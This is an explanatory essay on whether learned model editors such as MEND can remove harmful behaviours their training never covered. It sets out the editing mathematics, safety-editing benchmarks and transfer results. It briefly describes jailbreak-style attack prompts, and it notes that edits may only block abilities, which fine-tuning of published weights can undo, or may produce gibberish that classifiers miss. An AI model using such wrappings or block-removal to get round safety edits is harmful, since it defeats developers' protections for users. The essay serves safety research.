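# Can meta-learned model editors remove harmful behaviours they were never trained to edit?

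## How a learned model editor works

Model editing means changing how a trained neural network responds to chosen inputs while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. It is useful to people who maintain language models because the older ways of correcting a mistake are clumsy. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) describes two of them. A developer could retrain the whole model on data that included the correction, but this costs too much to do for every error. The developer could instead keep a lookup table that overruled the model on the problem input, but the table stopped helping when someone phrased the input differently.

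A meta-learned model editor (or learned editor) is a small second network that makes such changes automatically. Its developers first train it on a large collection of example corrections, called the edit set, in a stage called meta-training. The trained editor can then take one new correction and output a change to the weights of the base model, which is the language model being fixed. MEND, the main editor considered here, was introduced in 2021 to update facts, and researchers have since tried it on harmful requests. But an edit set can only contain harms that somebody thought of in advance, and some harms that appear after a model's release will be of other kinds. It is hard to judge whether a learned editor still works on those harms without knowing what the editor computes and what its training rewards.

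### Three goals, for a fact and for a harm

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced MEND, begins with the example of a language model trained in 2019. Asked "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", such a model might still favour Theresa May over Boris Johnson. A good edit would make it answer "Boris Johnson" to that exact question (reliability), give the new answer to related inputs such as "Who is the UK PM?" (generality), and leave unrelated answers unchanged, such as which team Messi plays for (locality).

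Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, put the same goals into symbols. Write $f_0$ for the base model, $f_e$ for the edited model, $x_e$ and $y_e$ for the input and the wanted output of the edit, and $N(x_e)$ for the neighbourhood of inputs that ought to get the same correction. Then:

- reliability means $f_e(x_e) = y_e$;
- generality means $f_e(x) = y_e$ for every $x$ in $N(x_e)$;
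- locality means $f_e(x) = f_0(x)$ for every $x$ outside $N(x_e)$.

The same terms apply to safety edits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, built a benchmark called SafeEdit from questions like "Where can I sell stolen art pieces?" A model with ordinary safety training will often refuse that question on its own, but it can fail to refuse when the question is wrapped in an attack prompt, which is text meant to get the model to comply. For example, the prompt might promise a tip for good work and supply the opening words of the answer. The edit input is the question together with its wrapping, and the wanted output is an apology followed by a reason. Reliability means that the model refuses this wrapped question. Generality means that it also refuses the bare question, the question in a different wrapping, and perhaps other harmful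 questions. Locality means that it still helps someone who wants to sell a painting they own. Some of the edits that Wang and colleagues tried on the model Mistral-7B failed on locality, because the edited model apologised and declined when asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court.

The two examples differ most in the neighbourhood. For a fact, $N(x_e)$ is roughly the set of paraphrases, and people mostly agree on what belongs there. But *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that edits tend to fail near its border, on questions like "Who is the UK deputy PM?" For a harm, someone has to decide where the border is. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the example of bomb-making, where the model could withhold only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry that bears on them. No editing algorithm can settle that, because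 the answer depends on the policy of whoever runs the model.

### From a gradient to a weight change

The simplest way to edit a model is to fine-tune it on the one correction. The developer computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the likelihood of the wanted output, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that makes that output more likely. The gradient contains a lot of information about which weights matter for the correction, but fine-tuning on a single example overfits. When Mitchell and colleagues used fine-tuning to edit how a small GPT-2 model (82 million parameters) continued passages of text, the edits worked on only 29% of the edit inputs and their neighbours, and they damaged the model's predictions elsewhere. MEND's edits worked on 86% and did about a quarter of the damage. The difference in success rate was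 much smaller for question answering with an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, at 87% for fine-tuning and 89% for MEND.

MEND keeps the raw gradient as its input and trains a hypernetwork to reshape it. A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network, or a change to them. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, so its gradient has 100 million entries, and an editor that took all of them as input would be enormous. Mitchell and colleagues calculate that even a linear editor with a very restricted output would need $2d^3$ parameters for a layer of width $d$, which is two trillion for this layer.

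The way out is that the gradient has far less in it than its size suggests. Take one layer and one token of text. The layer multiplies its input vector $u$ by its weight matrix $W$ to get an output $z = Wu$. Write $\delta$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$, which ordinary backpropagation supplies anyway. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ affects only the $i$-th entry of the output, and it does so by multiplying the $j$-th entry of the input. By the chain rule,

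$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\, u_j, \qquad \text{or, for the whole matrix,} \qquad \nabla_W L = \delta u^\top .$$

So the gradient is an outer product, a multiplication table with $\delta$ down the side and $u$ along the top. With an input vector of $(1, 2)$ and an output gradient of $(0.5, -1)$ it comes to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

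At width two, this saves nothing because the two vectors hold four numbers, as many as the gradient itself. At width 10,000, the vectors hold 20,000 numbers, which determine all 100 million entries of the gradient.

MEND therefore never handles the full matrix as an input. An edit runs as follows. The base model processes the edit input and the wanted output, and the software stores $u$ and $\delta$ for each layer that the developer has chosen to make editable (in Mitchell and colleagues' experiments, feed-forward layers near the end of the network). The editor takes the two vectors, joined end to end, and returns two new vectors of the same sizes, $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$. Their outer product is the edit, and the new weights are

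$$\tilde{W} = W - \alpha\, \tilde{\delta}\, \tilde{u}^\top ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size that the system learns separately for each layer. A real correction has many tokens, each with its own pair of vectors. The editor transforms every pair separately and adds up the results.

After the edit, if another input $v$ reaches the layer, the edit shifts the layer's output by $-\alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\,(\tilde{u} \cdot v)$. The editor can therefore change $\tilde{\delta}$ to control the direction in which the output moves, and $\tilde{u}$ to control which inputs the edit affects and how strongly. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that a rephrasing of the edit input reaches the layer as $(1, 1)$ and an unrelated input as $(0, 1)$. Suppose also that the editor leaves $\delta$ unchanged, replaces $u = (1, 2)$ with $\tilde{u} = (1, 0)$, and uses a step size of 0.5 instead of the raw gradient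 step's 0.1.

| Input reaching the layer | Shift from the raw gradient | Shift from the reshaped one |
|---|---|---|
| Edit input (1, 2) | (−0.25, 0.5) | (−0.25, 0.5) |
| Rephrasing (1, 1) | (−0.15, 0.3) | (−0.25, 0.5) |
| Unrelated input (0, 1) | (−0.1, 0.2) | (0, 0) |

Both edits have the same effect on the edit input. The raw gradient has a weaker effect on the rephrasing and also affects the unrelated input. The reshaped gradient has its full effect on the rephrasing and leaves the unrelated input unaffected. The numbers are only an illustration, since a real model has many layers with non-linear steps between them, but they give a fair idea of what a learned editor does. It has to learn from its edit set which features of the layer's input identify what is being corrected and which are incidental. For questions about countries and prime ministers, that knowledge might concern names and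 relations. It is not obvious that this would help with a request to find a fence for stolen paintings.

### Where the editor starts

Inside, the editor is a plain network with one hidden layer. If $z$ now stands for the two joined vectors, it computes

$$h = z + \sigma\big(s_1 \odot (U_1 V_1 z + b) + o_1\big), \qquad g(z) = h + \sigma\big(s_2 \odot U_2 V_2 h + o_2\big).$$

Each half adds a correction to its input. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The matrices $U$ and $V$ are thin, which keeps the editor's size roughly proportional to the layer's width. Layers of the same shape share one editor, and the scales $s$ and offsets $o$ adjust it somewhat for each layer.

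Mitchell and colleagues set $U_1$ and $U_2$ to zero at the start of meta-training. Both corrections then vanish, and the editor returns exactly what went in. Before it has learned anything, in other words, a learned editor of this design makes a plain gradient step. (There is a wrinkle. The entries of $u$ and $\delta$ can differ in size by several orders of magnitude, so MEND first normalises each one to zero mean and unit variance. Strictly speaking, the untrained editor makes a shifted and rescaled gradient step.)

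Both choices matter a lot on hard edits. In the text-continuation task with the small GPT-2 model, edit success fell from 86% to 27% with a random start instead of the identity, and to 2% without the normalisation. On simpler question-answering edits, the same changes lowered success by only a few points.

This design gives the editor a starting point even for unfamiliar harms, because it assumes that the raw gradient is a sensible initial edit, and a raw gradient exists for any correction, whether of a harmful behaviour or a factual error. But nothing in the design makes a trained editor fall back on the raw gradient when a correction is unlike anything in the edit set. Once training has moved $U_1$ and $U_2$ away from zero, the editor applies the same learned adjustments to all input vectors. The normalisation also depends on the edit set, because MEND computes its means and variances there.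 If harmful requests produce activations with a different spread from factual questions, an editor trained on facts will scale them by the wrong amounts.

### What meta-training rewards

Each entry in the edit set has three parts. One of Mitchell and colleagues' entries pairs the question "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?" with the answer "South America", adds a rephrasing of the question with the same answer, and includes a question about a character from the television series EastEnders to represent unrelated inputs. In each round of meta-training, the current editor uses the first pair to produce a temporarily edited model. The training procedure then computes two losses on that model and adjusts the editor's parameters to lower them, leaving the base model's own weights unchanged.

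The edit loss is

$$L_e = -\log p_{\text{edited}}(y'_e \mid x'_e),$$

where $x'_e$ and $y'_e$ are the rephrased input and its answer. It is small when the edited model gives the wanted answer a high probability. Since the loss uses the rephrasing, an edit that fixes only the exact original wording scores badly, so this loss rewards generality, and reliability along with it. The locality loss is

$$L_{\text{loc}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}}) \,\big\|\, p_{\text{edited}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big).$$

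The KL divergence measures how far the edited model's predicted probability distribution for the unrelated input $x_{\text{loc}}$ is from the base model's. It is zero when the two are identical. The total loss is $0.1\,L_e + L_{\text{loc}}$.

With these weights, an edit that leaves the wanted answer at a probability of only 10% adds $0.1 \times 2.30 = 0.23$ to the loss. An edit that flattens an unrelated two-way prediction from 80/20 to 50/50 adds about 0.19. The loss therefore penalises a correction that almost completely fails about as much as one substantial change to an unrelated prediction.

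Neither loss depends on whether an edit is true or harmful. Many of the answers in the edit set are fictitious. One entry says the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin was born in Addis Ababa, when she was born in Berkeley. Mitchell and colleagues defend it as a fair test of whether the editor can perform the general type of edit in which a person's birthplace changes. This helps if MEND is to be used on harmful behaviour, because the method has no built-in restriction to correct facts. The difficulty is that Mitchell and colleagues describe the edit set as data that "specifies the types of edits that will be made", so they assumed the editor would meet the kinds of correction it had trained on. They suggested that future work might use MEND to reduce toxic text, but their experiments covered only fact-checking, question answering and continuations of Wikipedia passages.

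The locality loss also has a weakness, because its unrelated inputs are drawn at random and are nearly always easy to leave unchanged. After MEND taught a T5 model that Opel makes the Astra, the model still credited the Mustang to Ford and the Wrangler to Jeep, but it now gave Opel as the maker of Ford's F-150 and Volkswagen's Golf. Mitchell and colleagues attribute such errors to locality examples that were not challenging enough. The problem would be worse in an edit set for harmful requests. A random harmless question hardly ever resembles a harmful one, so it offers little protection against an edit that makes the model refuse every request similar to the harmful one.

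### Where MEND came from

Before there were separate editors, Sinitsin and colleagues trained the base model itself so that a few ordinary gradient steps would edit it cleanly. Their loss added an edit term and a locality term to the model's usual objective. In an image classifier, this cut the average change in test error after an edit from 3.8 to 1.4 percentage points with almost no loss of accuracy, but it required further training of the whole base model and a lot of memory. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, instead trained a separate hypernetwork called KnowledgeEditor. It takes the text of the correction (that the capital of Namibia is Windhoek, for example) and produces a gate, a scaling and an offset for the raw gradient. When they left the gradient out, training converged far too slowly. MEND leaves out the text and uses only the factored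 gradient. On models of 2.7 to 11 billion parameters, KnowledgeEditor's edits almost never succeeded, while MEND's succeeded 81% to 89% of the time. Later editors in the same family are designed mainly to make many edits to one model.

Researchers are still training hypernetworks to write weight changes, but several systems from 2026 work from text, with no gradient as input. They turn the text directly into a LoRA, a compact add-on to a model's weights. *SHINE* (2026) does this for a passage of context in a single forward pass, and *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) does it for a single query. *vSFT* (2026) is closer to editing because its hypernetwork converts a supervisor's spoken-style feedback into weight updates for an agent while the agent is working. Generalising from text is very different from generalising from gradients, so these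 systems' successes on unseen tasks are evidence about MEND only by analogy.

### What "never trained to edit" can mean

A case can be new to an editor in at least five ways, some much harder to handle than others. For example, an editor's edit set might consist of requests about theft and fraud, each wrapped in one of a few dozen attack prompts and paired with a refusal.

| What is new | Example for this editor |
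|---|---|
| A new example | Another question about stolen goods, in a familiar wrapping |
| A new wording or attack prompt | The same sort of question inside a role-play story that the edit set lacks |
| A new category of harm | A request that could lead to physical injury |
| A new kind of behaviour | Agreeing with a user's false belief, where the correction is an honest answer and not a refusal |
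| A changed base model | A familiar request, after fine-tuning or earlier edits have altered the model's weights |

Model editing papers usually test editors on new examples. Mitchell and colleagues drew their test edits from the same datasets as their training edits, so their high scores are weak evidence of performance on anything further down the table. The question of unfamiliar harms mainly concerns new categories (called held-out when an experimenter deliberately leaves them out of the edit set) and new kinds of behaviour.

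How difficult a new category is for a learned editor depends on how far its inputs and wanted outputs differ from those in training. SafeEdit sorts its 540 harmful questions into nine categories, which Wang and colleagues took from existing safety frameworks. The editor receives activations and output gradients, not the category labels. The wanted outputs are much alike across all nine categories, because Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to open every safe response with the same apology before giving a reason. An editor trained on eight of the categories would therefore already be well trained to produce that apology, but it might not have learned to pick out requests in the ninth. With a new kind of behaviour, both the inputs that should trigger the edit and the output it should produce are unfamiliar. Going from updating facts to refusing requests is a change of this kind, and probably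 a bigger one than going from fraud to violence.

An editor can also fail on harms it was trained to edit if the base model has changed. Mazzia and colleagues point out that editors like MEND depend on the base model weights they were trained with, so they get worse as the model drifts from those weights and eventually stop working. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that one editor could be trained on several base models at once, but only as a theoretical advantage of keeping the editor separate from the model.

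How widely a single edit spreads is a separate question from whether the editor can produce good edits for harms it never trained on. Wang and colleagues edit a model on one wrapped question, then test it on the bare question, on the same question in other wrappings, and on other questions in both the same wrapping and other wrappings. If an edit about stolen art also makes the model refuse to explain how to counterfeit money, that edit has spread widely, but this doesn't show whether the editor could produce a good edit from a counterfeiting example without having trained on one. An editor might do well on either measure and badly on the other. When an edit does spread widely, the editor's own limits matter less, because correcting a familiar harm might also correct an unfamiliar one without a second edit.

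Somebody has to know about a harm before they can edit it. Wang and colleagues define a detoxifying edit as a function of the base model and three texts: the adversarial input, an unsafe response and a safe response. MEND needs only the input and the desired output. In both cases, a person must already have found the input that goes wrong and decided what the model should have said, even if the behaviour was wholly absent from the editor's training. A learned editor cannot search for harms, but if it generalises well enough, it might shorten the time between discovering a harm and removing it from the model.

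### Removing a behaviour and blocking it

If the model refuses after an edit, the edit may have removed the harmful behaviour in the strict sense, meaning that the model has lost the ability behind it. Or the edit may have only blocked the behaviour and left that ability intact.

The strictest definition of removal comes from work on machine unlearning, which tries to undo the effect of particular training data. Yoon and colleagues argue that "unlearning" should refer only to methods whose result is approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained from scratch without that data. Model editing doesn't meet that standard because, they write, it works "by overwriting behaviors rather than removing the influence of the forget set" (the data to be forgotten). The standard is hard to apply to most harms, because nobody can list the documents that taught a model to help thieves. A more practical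 test is whether an adversary can get the behaviour back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks methods this way, from those that hold only under ordinary prompting to true forgetting, which would hold even against an attacker with access to the weights. The survey calls true forgetting an open challenge. Yoon and colleagues cite several results in which paraphrases, a little further fine-tuning, or even quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) brought back material that a model had supposedly forgotten.

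Some evidence also comes from inside the models. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied a GPT-2 model before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO removed the toxic output but not the capabilities behind it, which the model had learned to bypass. Lee and colleagues could restore the toxicity with a simple method. To test whether editing does better, Wang and colleagues used a probe to estimate how toxic certain weights in Mistral-7B were. DPO and ordinary fine-tuning left those weights almost unchanged and steered activity around them. Their editing method, DINM, which fine-tunes the one layer where safe and unsafe responses differ most, lowered the toxicity of the weights by 2.72%. They interpret this as a step towards erasing the behaviour, though they call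 the mechanism hypothetical. Such a small reduction seems weak evidence of erasure, even if the edited model refused far more often.

MEND's losses give a reason to expect its edits to block an ability rather than remove it. Both losses depend only on the edited model's outputs, so an edit that destroys an ability scores the same as one that bypasses it, provided the outputs match. If anything, the locality loss favours bypassing, because it penalises changes to the rest of the model's behaviour. A block that withstands attack may still be enough for a company that serves a model through its own interface and only has to stop users from getting a certain kind of answer. But if the company publishes the weights, anyone can remove the block by fine-tuning.

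An edit can also make a model look safe by breaking it. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this pseudo-detoxification in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*. They edited several models with DINM and tested them on 50 harmful prompts. Unsafe answers almost disappeared, but many of the replies had collapsed into repetition, such as the word "car" over and over. Safety classifiers typically do not flag such text as harmful, so the edit appears to have worked. Stronger edits gave fewer unsafe answers and more gibberish. The study left out MEND, partly because training its auxiliary network would have needed a lot of data in several languages, so it is unclear how often MEND causes this collapse. MEND's edit loss does penalise it, since a model that produces gibberish gives the wanted refusal a low probability, but only during meta-training and only for the kinds of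 correction in the edit set.

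## Three answers and the reasoning behind each

Nobody seems to have argued at length about whether learned editors can handle unfamiliar harms, but research on model editing suggests three answers. On the transfer view, a learned editor can correct kinds of harm that were absent from its edit set. On the edit-set view, it can't be relied on outside that set. On the dispensability view, the question hardly matters because a simpler tool would work at least as well. Each answer is partly a reconstruction, so this section separates the premises that researchers hold from those added here to complete the argument.

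### The transfer view

1. The raw gradient for a correction already indicates which weights matter and which way to move them. This is as true of an unforeseen harm as of an outdated fact.
2. The raw gradient lacks precision. It does too little to related inputs and too much to unrelated ones, and meta-training teaches the editor to fix both faults.
3. An editor that trains on many kinds of correction cannot succeed by learning the peculiarities of one kind, so it has to learn a general way of making edits precise.
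4. Therefore, an editor with a varied enough edit set will make precise edits for harms that the set does not contain.

The MEND paper supports the first two premises. Mitchell and colleagues call the gradient an "information-rich starting point for editing". Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2024) built *InstructEdit*, a version of MEND that also receives a short description of the editing task, in the hope that the third premise holds. They conclude that training on more tasks makes an editor better at unseen ones. But their tasks concerned facts and a chatbot's opinions, and they warn that entirely new types of edit would bring further difficulties. The conclusion about harms is therefore an extrapolation.

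Mitchell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a correction, with the locality loss added as a penalty, did not match their learned editor, MEND. This answers the objection to the second premise that precision needs no learned editor. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, plain fine-tuning succeeded on 80% of edits and raised the model's perplexity (its average uncertainty about the next word) by 0.125. Adding the penalty cut success to 36% and only reduced the perplexity increase to 0.109. MEND succeeded on 88% of edits and raised perplexity by 0.031. On the smaller GPT-Neo, the penalty protected the model even better than MEND did, but only 40% of edits worked, against MEND's 81%. MEND had therefore learned something about making edits that the penalty alone could not supply.

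It is less clear that variety forces an editor to learn something general. A large enough network could learn a separate method for each kind of correction, and a way to select the right one. Such an editor would do well on every kind of correction in its edit set but might fail on a new kind.

### Doubts about the gradient

In 2022 Mitchell and colleagues, the five researchers behind MEND, questioned the transfer view's starting point. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* hypothesises that gradients are "an impoverished signal for model editing". They reasoned that a neural network may use quite different parts for different inputs. The gradient from one question mainly reflects the parts that handled it, so it may reveal little about a distant but related question that other parts handle. If that is right, the gradient from a request about stolen paintings might contain little information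 about the weights that handle a request to launder the proceeds.

Their alternative, SERAC, leaves the base model's weights unchanged and stores each correction as text. For each new input, a small classifier predicts whether any stored correction applies. If one does, a second small model answers using that correction. Otherwise, the base model answers.

Mitchell and colleagues compared the methods on a T5 model with 770 million parameters, making ten factual edits at a time. In the easy version of the test, the related inputs were rephrasings of the edit and the unrelated inputs were random examples from the dataset. In the hard version, the unrelated inputs closely resembled the edit, and the related inputs included questions whose answers followed logically from it, such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" after an edit about who leads the UK.

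| Method | Related inputs answered correctly, easy / hard | Unrelated answers changed, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57% / 32% | 5% / 11% |
| MEND | 82% / 48% | 19% / 26% |
| SERAC | 99% / 91% | 1% / 3% |

MEND's edits missed half of the hard related questions and changed a quarter of the answers they should have left alone. Interference between the ten edits probably explains some of this, since MEND does better with one. Still, the result is worrying for safety work, where the inputs near the border matter most. Fine-tuning, which uses the same gradient, missed even more of the related questions but changed fewer of the unrelated answers. The criticism therefore applies to gradient-based editing in general and gives no particular reason to prefer fine-tuning to MEND.

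Mitchell and colleagues also object that editors like MEND need retraining for every new base model, which takes more compute as models get larger. A company that replaced its model would have to repeat meta-training before it could patch the new one with such an editor. SERAC needs no access to the base model's activations or gradients, and one trained copy worked on T5 models of several sizes, with over 92% success even on the hard questions.

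SERAC still faces the problem of unfamiliar harms, however, because its classifier and its answering model both learn from example edits, a limitation that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. The classifier was the weaker part, recognising about 86% of the hard related questions, while the answering model got 99% of them right. With a new kind of harm, the classifier would have to judge which requests a correction covers without having seen similar cases.

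### The edit-set view

1. Meta-training changes the editor only in ways that lower its losses on the edit set.
2. A new kind of harm can produce activations and output gradients with features that are rare or absent in that set.
3. For those features, nothing in meta-training rewards an accurate edit, and the locality loss may have taught the editor to suppress them.
4. Therefore, a learned editor has no dependable effect on harms unlike those in its edit set, even where the raw gradient would have helped.

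The first premise describes the training procedure and is hard to dispute. The conclusion fits the MEND paper's assumption that later edits would be of the same types as those in the edit set. In *UltraEdit*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) go further, writing that hypernetwork editors "often generalize poorly", though they say this to motivate a rival method. The argument about suppressed features is a reconstruction from MEND's two losses.

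The absence of constraint does not prove that the editor will fail, since neural networks regularly do sensible things on inputs that their training did not cover. The view is more plausible as a claim about dependability, because a developer could not tell from good results on the edit set what the editor will do with a new harm.

### A toy editor with two directions

A very simple linear editor shows how the failure could come about. This is an illustration with convenient numbers, not a model of MEND. Suppose that corrections can move a model's weights in two directions. Moving in direction 1 makes the model refuse requests about fraud, and moving in direction 2 makes it refuse requests that could lead to physical injury. A refusal needs a step of 1.0. If the raw gradient has components $g_1$ and $g_2$, the editor multiplies each by its own factor and takes the steps

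$$s_1 = 0.1\, m_1 g_1, \qquad s_2 = 0.1\, m_2 g_2,$$

where 0.1 is the step size. Both factors start at 1, just as an untrained MEND editor starts from the raw gradient.

Now train this editor on fraud alone, with $g_1 = 1$ in every example. Let the edit loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - s_1)^2$, which is zero when the fraud correction works. Let the locality loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}s_2^2$, since movement in direction 2 disturbs requests that have nothing to do with fraud. The slopes of the total loss are

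$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_1} = -0.1\,(1 - 0.1\, m_1), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_2} = 0.01\, g_2^2\, m_2 .$$

Training raises $m_1$ to 10, where the first slope reaches zero. If the gradients of the fraud examples have no component in direction 2, then $g_2 = 0$, the second slope is zero throughout, and $m_2$ stays at 1. If they have even a slight component there, the second slope is positive and training shrinks $m_2$. Suppose $m_2$ has fallen to 0.1 when training stops. Someone then discovers an injury-related harm whose raw gradient lies wholly in direction 2, with $g_2 = 1$.

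| Correction | Factor | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10 | 1.0 | The model refuses |
| Injury, if training never touched direction 2 | 1 | 0.1 | A tenth of the change needed |
| Injury, if the locality loss shrank direction 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | The behaviour stays |

In the middle row, the editor has taken one ordinary fine-tuning step. Its training didn't help, but ten such steps would complete the correction. In the last row, training made the edit worse. The editor's step is ten times smaller than the raw gradient's because the editor learned to treat the change that the new correction needs as a side effect.

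The toy example leaves out at least two things that could change the outcome. One is that harms may share directions. If a new harm had a raw gradient of $(0.8, 0.6)$, the editor that never touched direction 2 would produce a step of $(0.8, 0.06)$. The shared part would be corrected in full, which might be enough for a refusal. Sharing is plausible for refusals because their wording varies little, so the output gradients $\delta$ may resemble those the editor was trained on even when the layer's inputs $u$ do not. There is a little evidence that handling $\delta$ well would help. Mitchell and colleagues report that, on an 82-million-parameter model, a variant of MEND that reshaped only $\delta$ succeeded on 80% of edits, against 86% for the full version. The variant also did about twice as much damage to other predictions, so an editor that handled only $\delta$ well might produce refusals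 in too many places.

The toy editor also omits nonlinearity. It keeps its two directions separate, so what it learns about fraud cannot affect an injury correction. A real editor has hidden units that respond to mixtures of features, so an injury-related gradient could activate an adjustment learned from fraud. This could make the edit better, weaker, or strong in the wrong direction. The toy example therefore shows that an editor can perform well on the edit set and still fail outside it, but it can't show how often a real editor fails.

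### The dispensability view

1. If one corrective example about one harm makes a model refuse other harms too, the base model must already handle those harms in a related way, because the example contained no information about them.
2. A method without meta-training can exploit this structure. DINM, for instance, tunes one layer on a single example.
3. For corrections in general, well-designed fine-tuning or a fixed formula performs about as well as a learned editor.
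4. Therefore, a developer who faces a new harm has little reason to use a learned editor, whether or not it would work.

This argument is an interpretation of the DINM results, and no one has defended it in full for harmful behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that different harms tend to trigger the same regions of a model, and they present it as an advantage that DINM needs no extra training, but they do not conclude that learned editors are unnecessary. It is also unclear what carried over, since some of DINM's apparent successes are broken output. But when Dong and colleagues counted repetitive output as a failure, one of their models, Qwen2-7B, still became safer on harms that the first few edits had not addressed.

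The third premise rests on tests with facts. UltraEdit starts from the same two vectors as MEND but combines them by formula. Stack the layer inputs for a batch of edits as the rows of a matrix $H$ and the rescaled gradients as the rows of $V$. The weight change is then

$$\Delta = (H^\top H + I)^{-1} H^\top V .$$

For a single edit with input $h$ and rescaled gradient $v$, this reduces to $h v^\top / (1 + \lVert h \rVert^2)$. Like the raw gradient, this is an outer product, but it is computed by a fixed rule instead of MEND's trained network. Gu and colleagues normalise new edits using running averages of past ones, so earlier edits have some influence. But the method has no meta-training through which it could learn to ignore an unfamiliar direction.

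*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared UltraEdit with RLEdit, a newer learned editor in MEND's family, on 3,000 factual edits. UltraEdit was more reliable in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and RLEdit in the other four. So the learned editor had no clear advantage even on the kind of correction it was built for.

Yang and colleagues' own fine-tuning method did far better than both. They argue that earlier studies handicapped fine-tuning by training on each edit until the model had learned it before moving to the next, so that later edits overwrote earlier ones. Their method instead cycled through all the edits repeatedly in small batches, and changed only one carefully chosen part of the model. On Llama-3-8B, with a standard set of factual questions, 99% of its edits worked, compared with 67% of RLEdit's, and the model's general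 abilities were about the same after either. The method was more reliable than its rivals in all nine combinations, but its edits did not always generalise better. On one dataset with Qwen2.5-7B, 12% of them carried over to altered prompts, compared with 19% of RLEdit's.

This is strong evidence that fine-tuning is a better tool than its reputation suggests, but the evidence applies less well to an urgent patch. A developer who has just discovered one harm has a single example, and cycling through a collection of one is the same as the older procedure. Yang and colleagues propose adding each new edit to a growing collection and fine-tuning again on all of it, which would help from the second patch onwards. For the first patch, the older comparisons are more relevant, and in some of them the learned editor did much better, as MEND did on the small GPT-2 model. Results on harmful requests are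 mixed. In Wang and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning one layer protected Llama 2 better than MEND did across other attacks and questions, but it protected Mistral-7B less well. So whether a learned editor is needed may depend on the base model.

### Where the views part

Only the transfer and edit-set views contradict each other. The dispensability view is compatible with either because it concerns whether a learned editor adds anything. The transfer view would predict a learned editor's success on a harm absent from its edit set, but so would the dispensability view if harms share enough structure in the base model.

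One experiment could separate them. A researcher would train one editor on every category of harm and another with one category held out, then use both to correct harms in that category, with carefully tuned fine-tuning as a third method. On the transfer view, the two editors should perform about equally well and beat fine-tuning. On the edit-set view, the editor that lacked the category should do clearly worse than the other. On the dispensability view, fine-tuning should match them both. No experiment of this design appears to have been published, so the choice between the views depends on narrower questions with more evidence behind them:

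- Does an editor that is good at one kind of correction keep any of its precision on another kind?
- On harmful requests, how much does a learned editor add to what fine-tuning achieves with the same example?
- Do different harms share enough inside the base model for a correction to one to reach the others?
- When a trained update rule meets an unfamiliar task, does it fall back on something like an ordinary gradient step, or do worse than that?
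- Does a more varied edit set produce a general skill, or only a longer list of special ones?
- Which kind of tool still works after many patches have changed the base model?

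## Whether skill at one kind of edit carries over to another

Researchers have studied transfer between kinds of edit mostly with factual edits. They train an editor on one set of factual corrections, then apply it to another set that differs in format, subject, or what the edited model must do. None of these experiments involves a harmful request, so they provide evidence about removing harmful behaviours only by analogy, and some of the analogies are much closer than others.

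### From one collection of facts to another

Zhang and colleagues designed InstructEdit after measuring how well a learned editor works on a dataset it was not trained on. They used three datasets of facts. ZsRE contains questions with short answers. CounterFact contains unfinished statements, for instance about a country's official language, which the edited model should complete with a false answer. Recent contains facts added to Wikidata, a public database, after July 2022. The table gives the percentage of edits that worked on the example they were made for.

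| Editor's training data | Tested on ZsRE | Tested on CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Recent | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| CounterFact | 40.3% | (same dataset) |
| ZsRE | (same dataset) | 59.4% |

On ZsRE, editors trained on another dataset scored 56 to 86 points lower on reliability than the editor trained on ZsRE itself. They did even worse on rephrased questions. The editor trained on Recent got 3% of them right, compared with 95% for the editor trained on ZsRE.

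These losses are large given how similar the datasets seem. All three are about named people, places and things, and in all three the correction is a short answer. The switch from statements to questions may explain some of the drop, because the editor's normalisation and learned adjustments both depend on the activations from its training. It can't explain all of it, because the editors trained on CounterFact and Recent differed so much in how well they worked on ZsRE. Since performance can drop this much between two sets of facts, it isn't safe to assume that an editor trained on facts will work on refusals.

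### Adding a description of the task

InstructEdit addresses this problem by starting each edit input with the task's name and a one-sentence description. For example, the ConvSent dataset contains edits that change a chatbot's attitude to a topic, with inputs like "What do you think of bananas?" Its description is an instruction to make the chatbot sound positive or negative about that topic. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 descriptions for each task, kept the ten clearest, and had GPT-4 improve them based on how well a trial editor performed.

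The description reaches the editor only through its effect on the base model. As the model processes the description, its attention layers carry information from it to the tokens that follow, which changes the layer inputs $u$ and output gradients $\delta$ for the correction. Two corrections from different tasks that would otherwise have produced similar vectors can then produce different ones, and the editor can learn to treat them differently.

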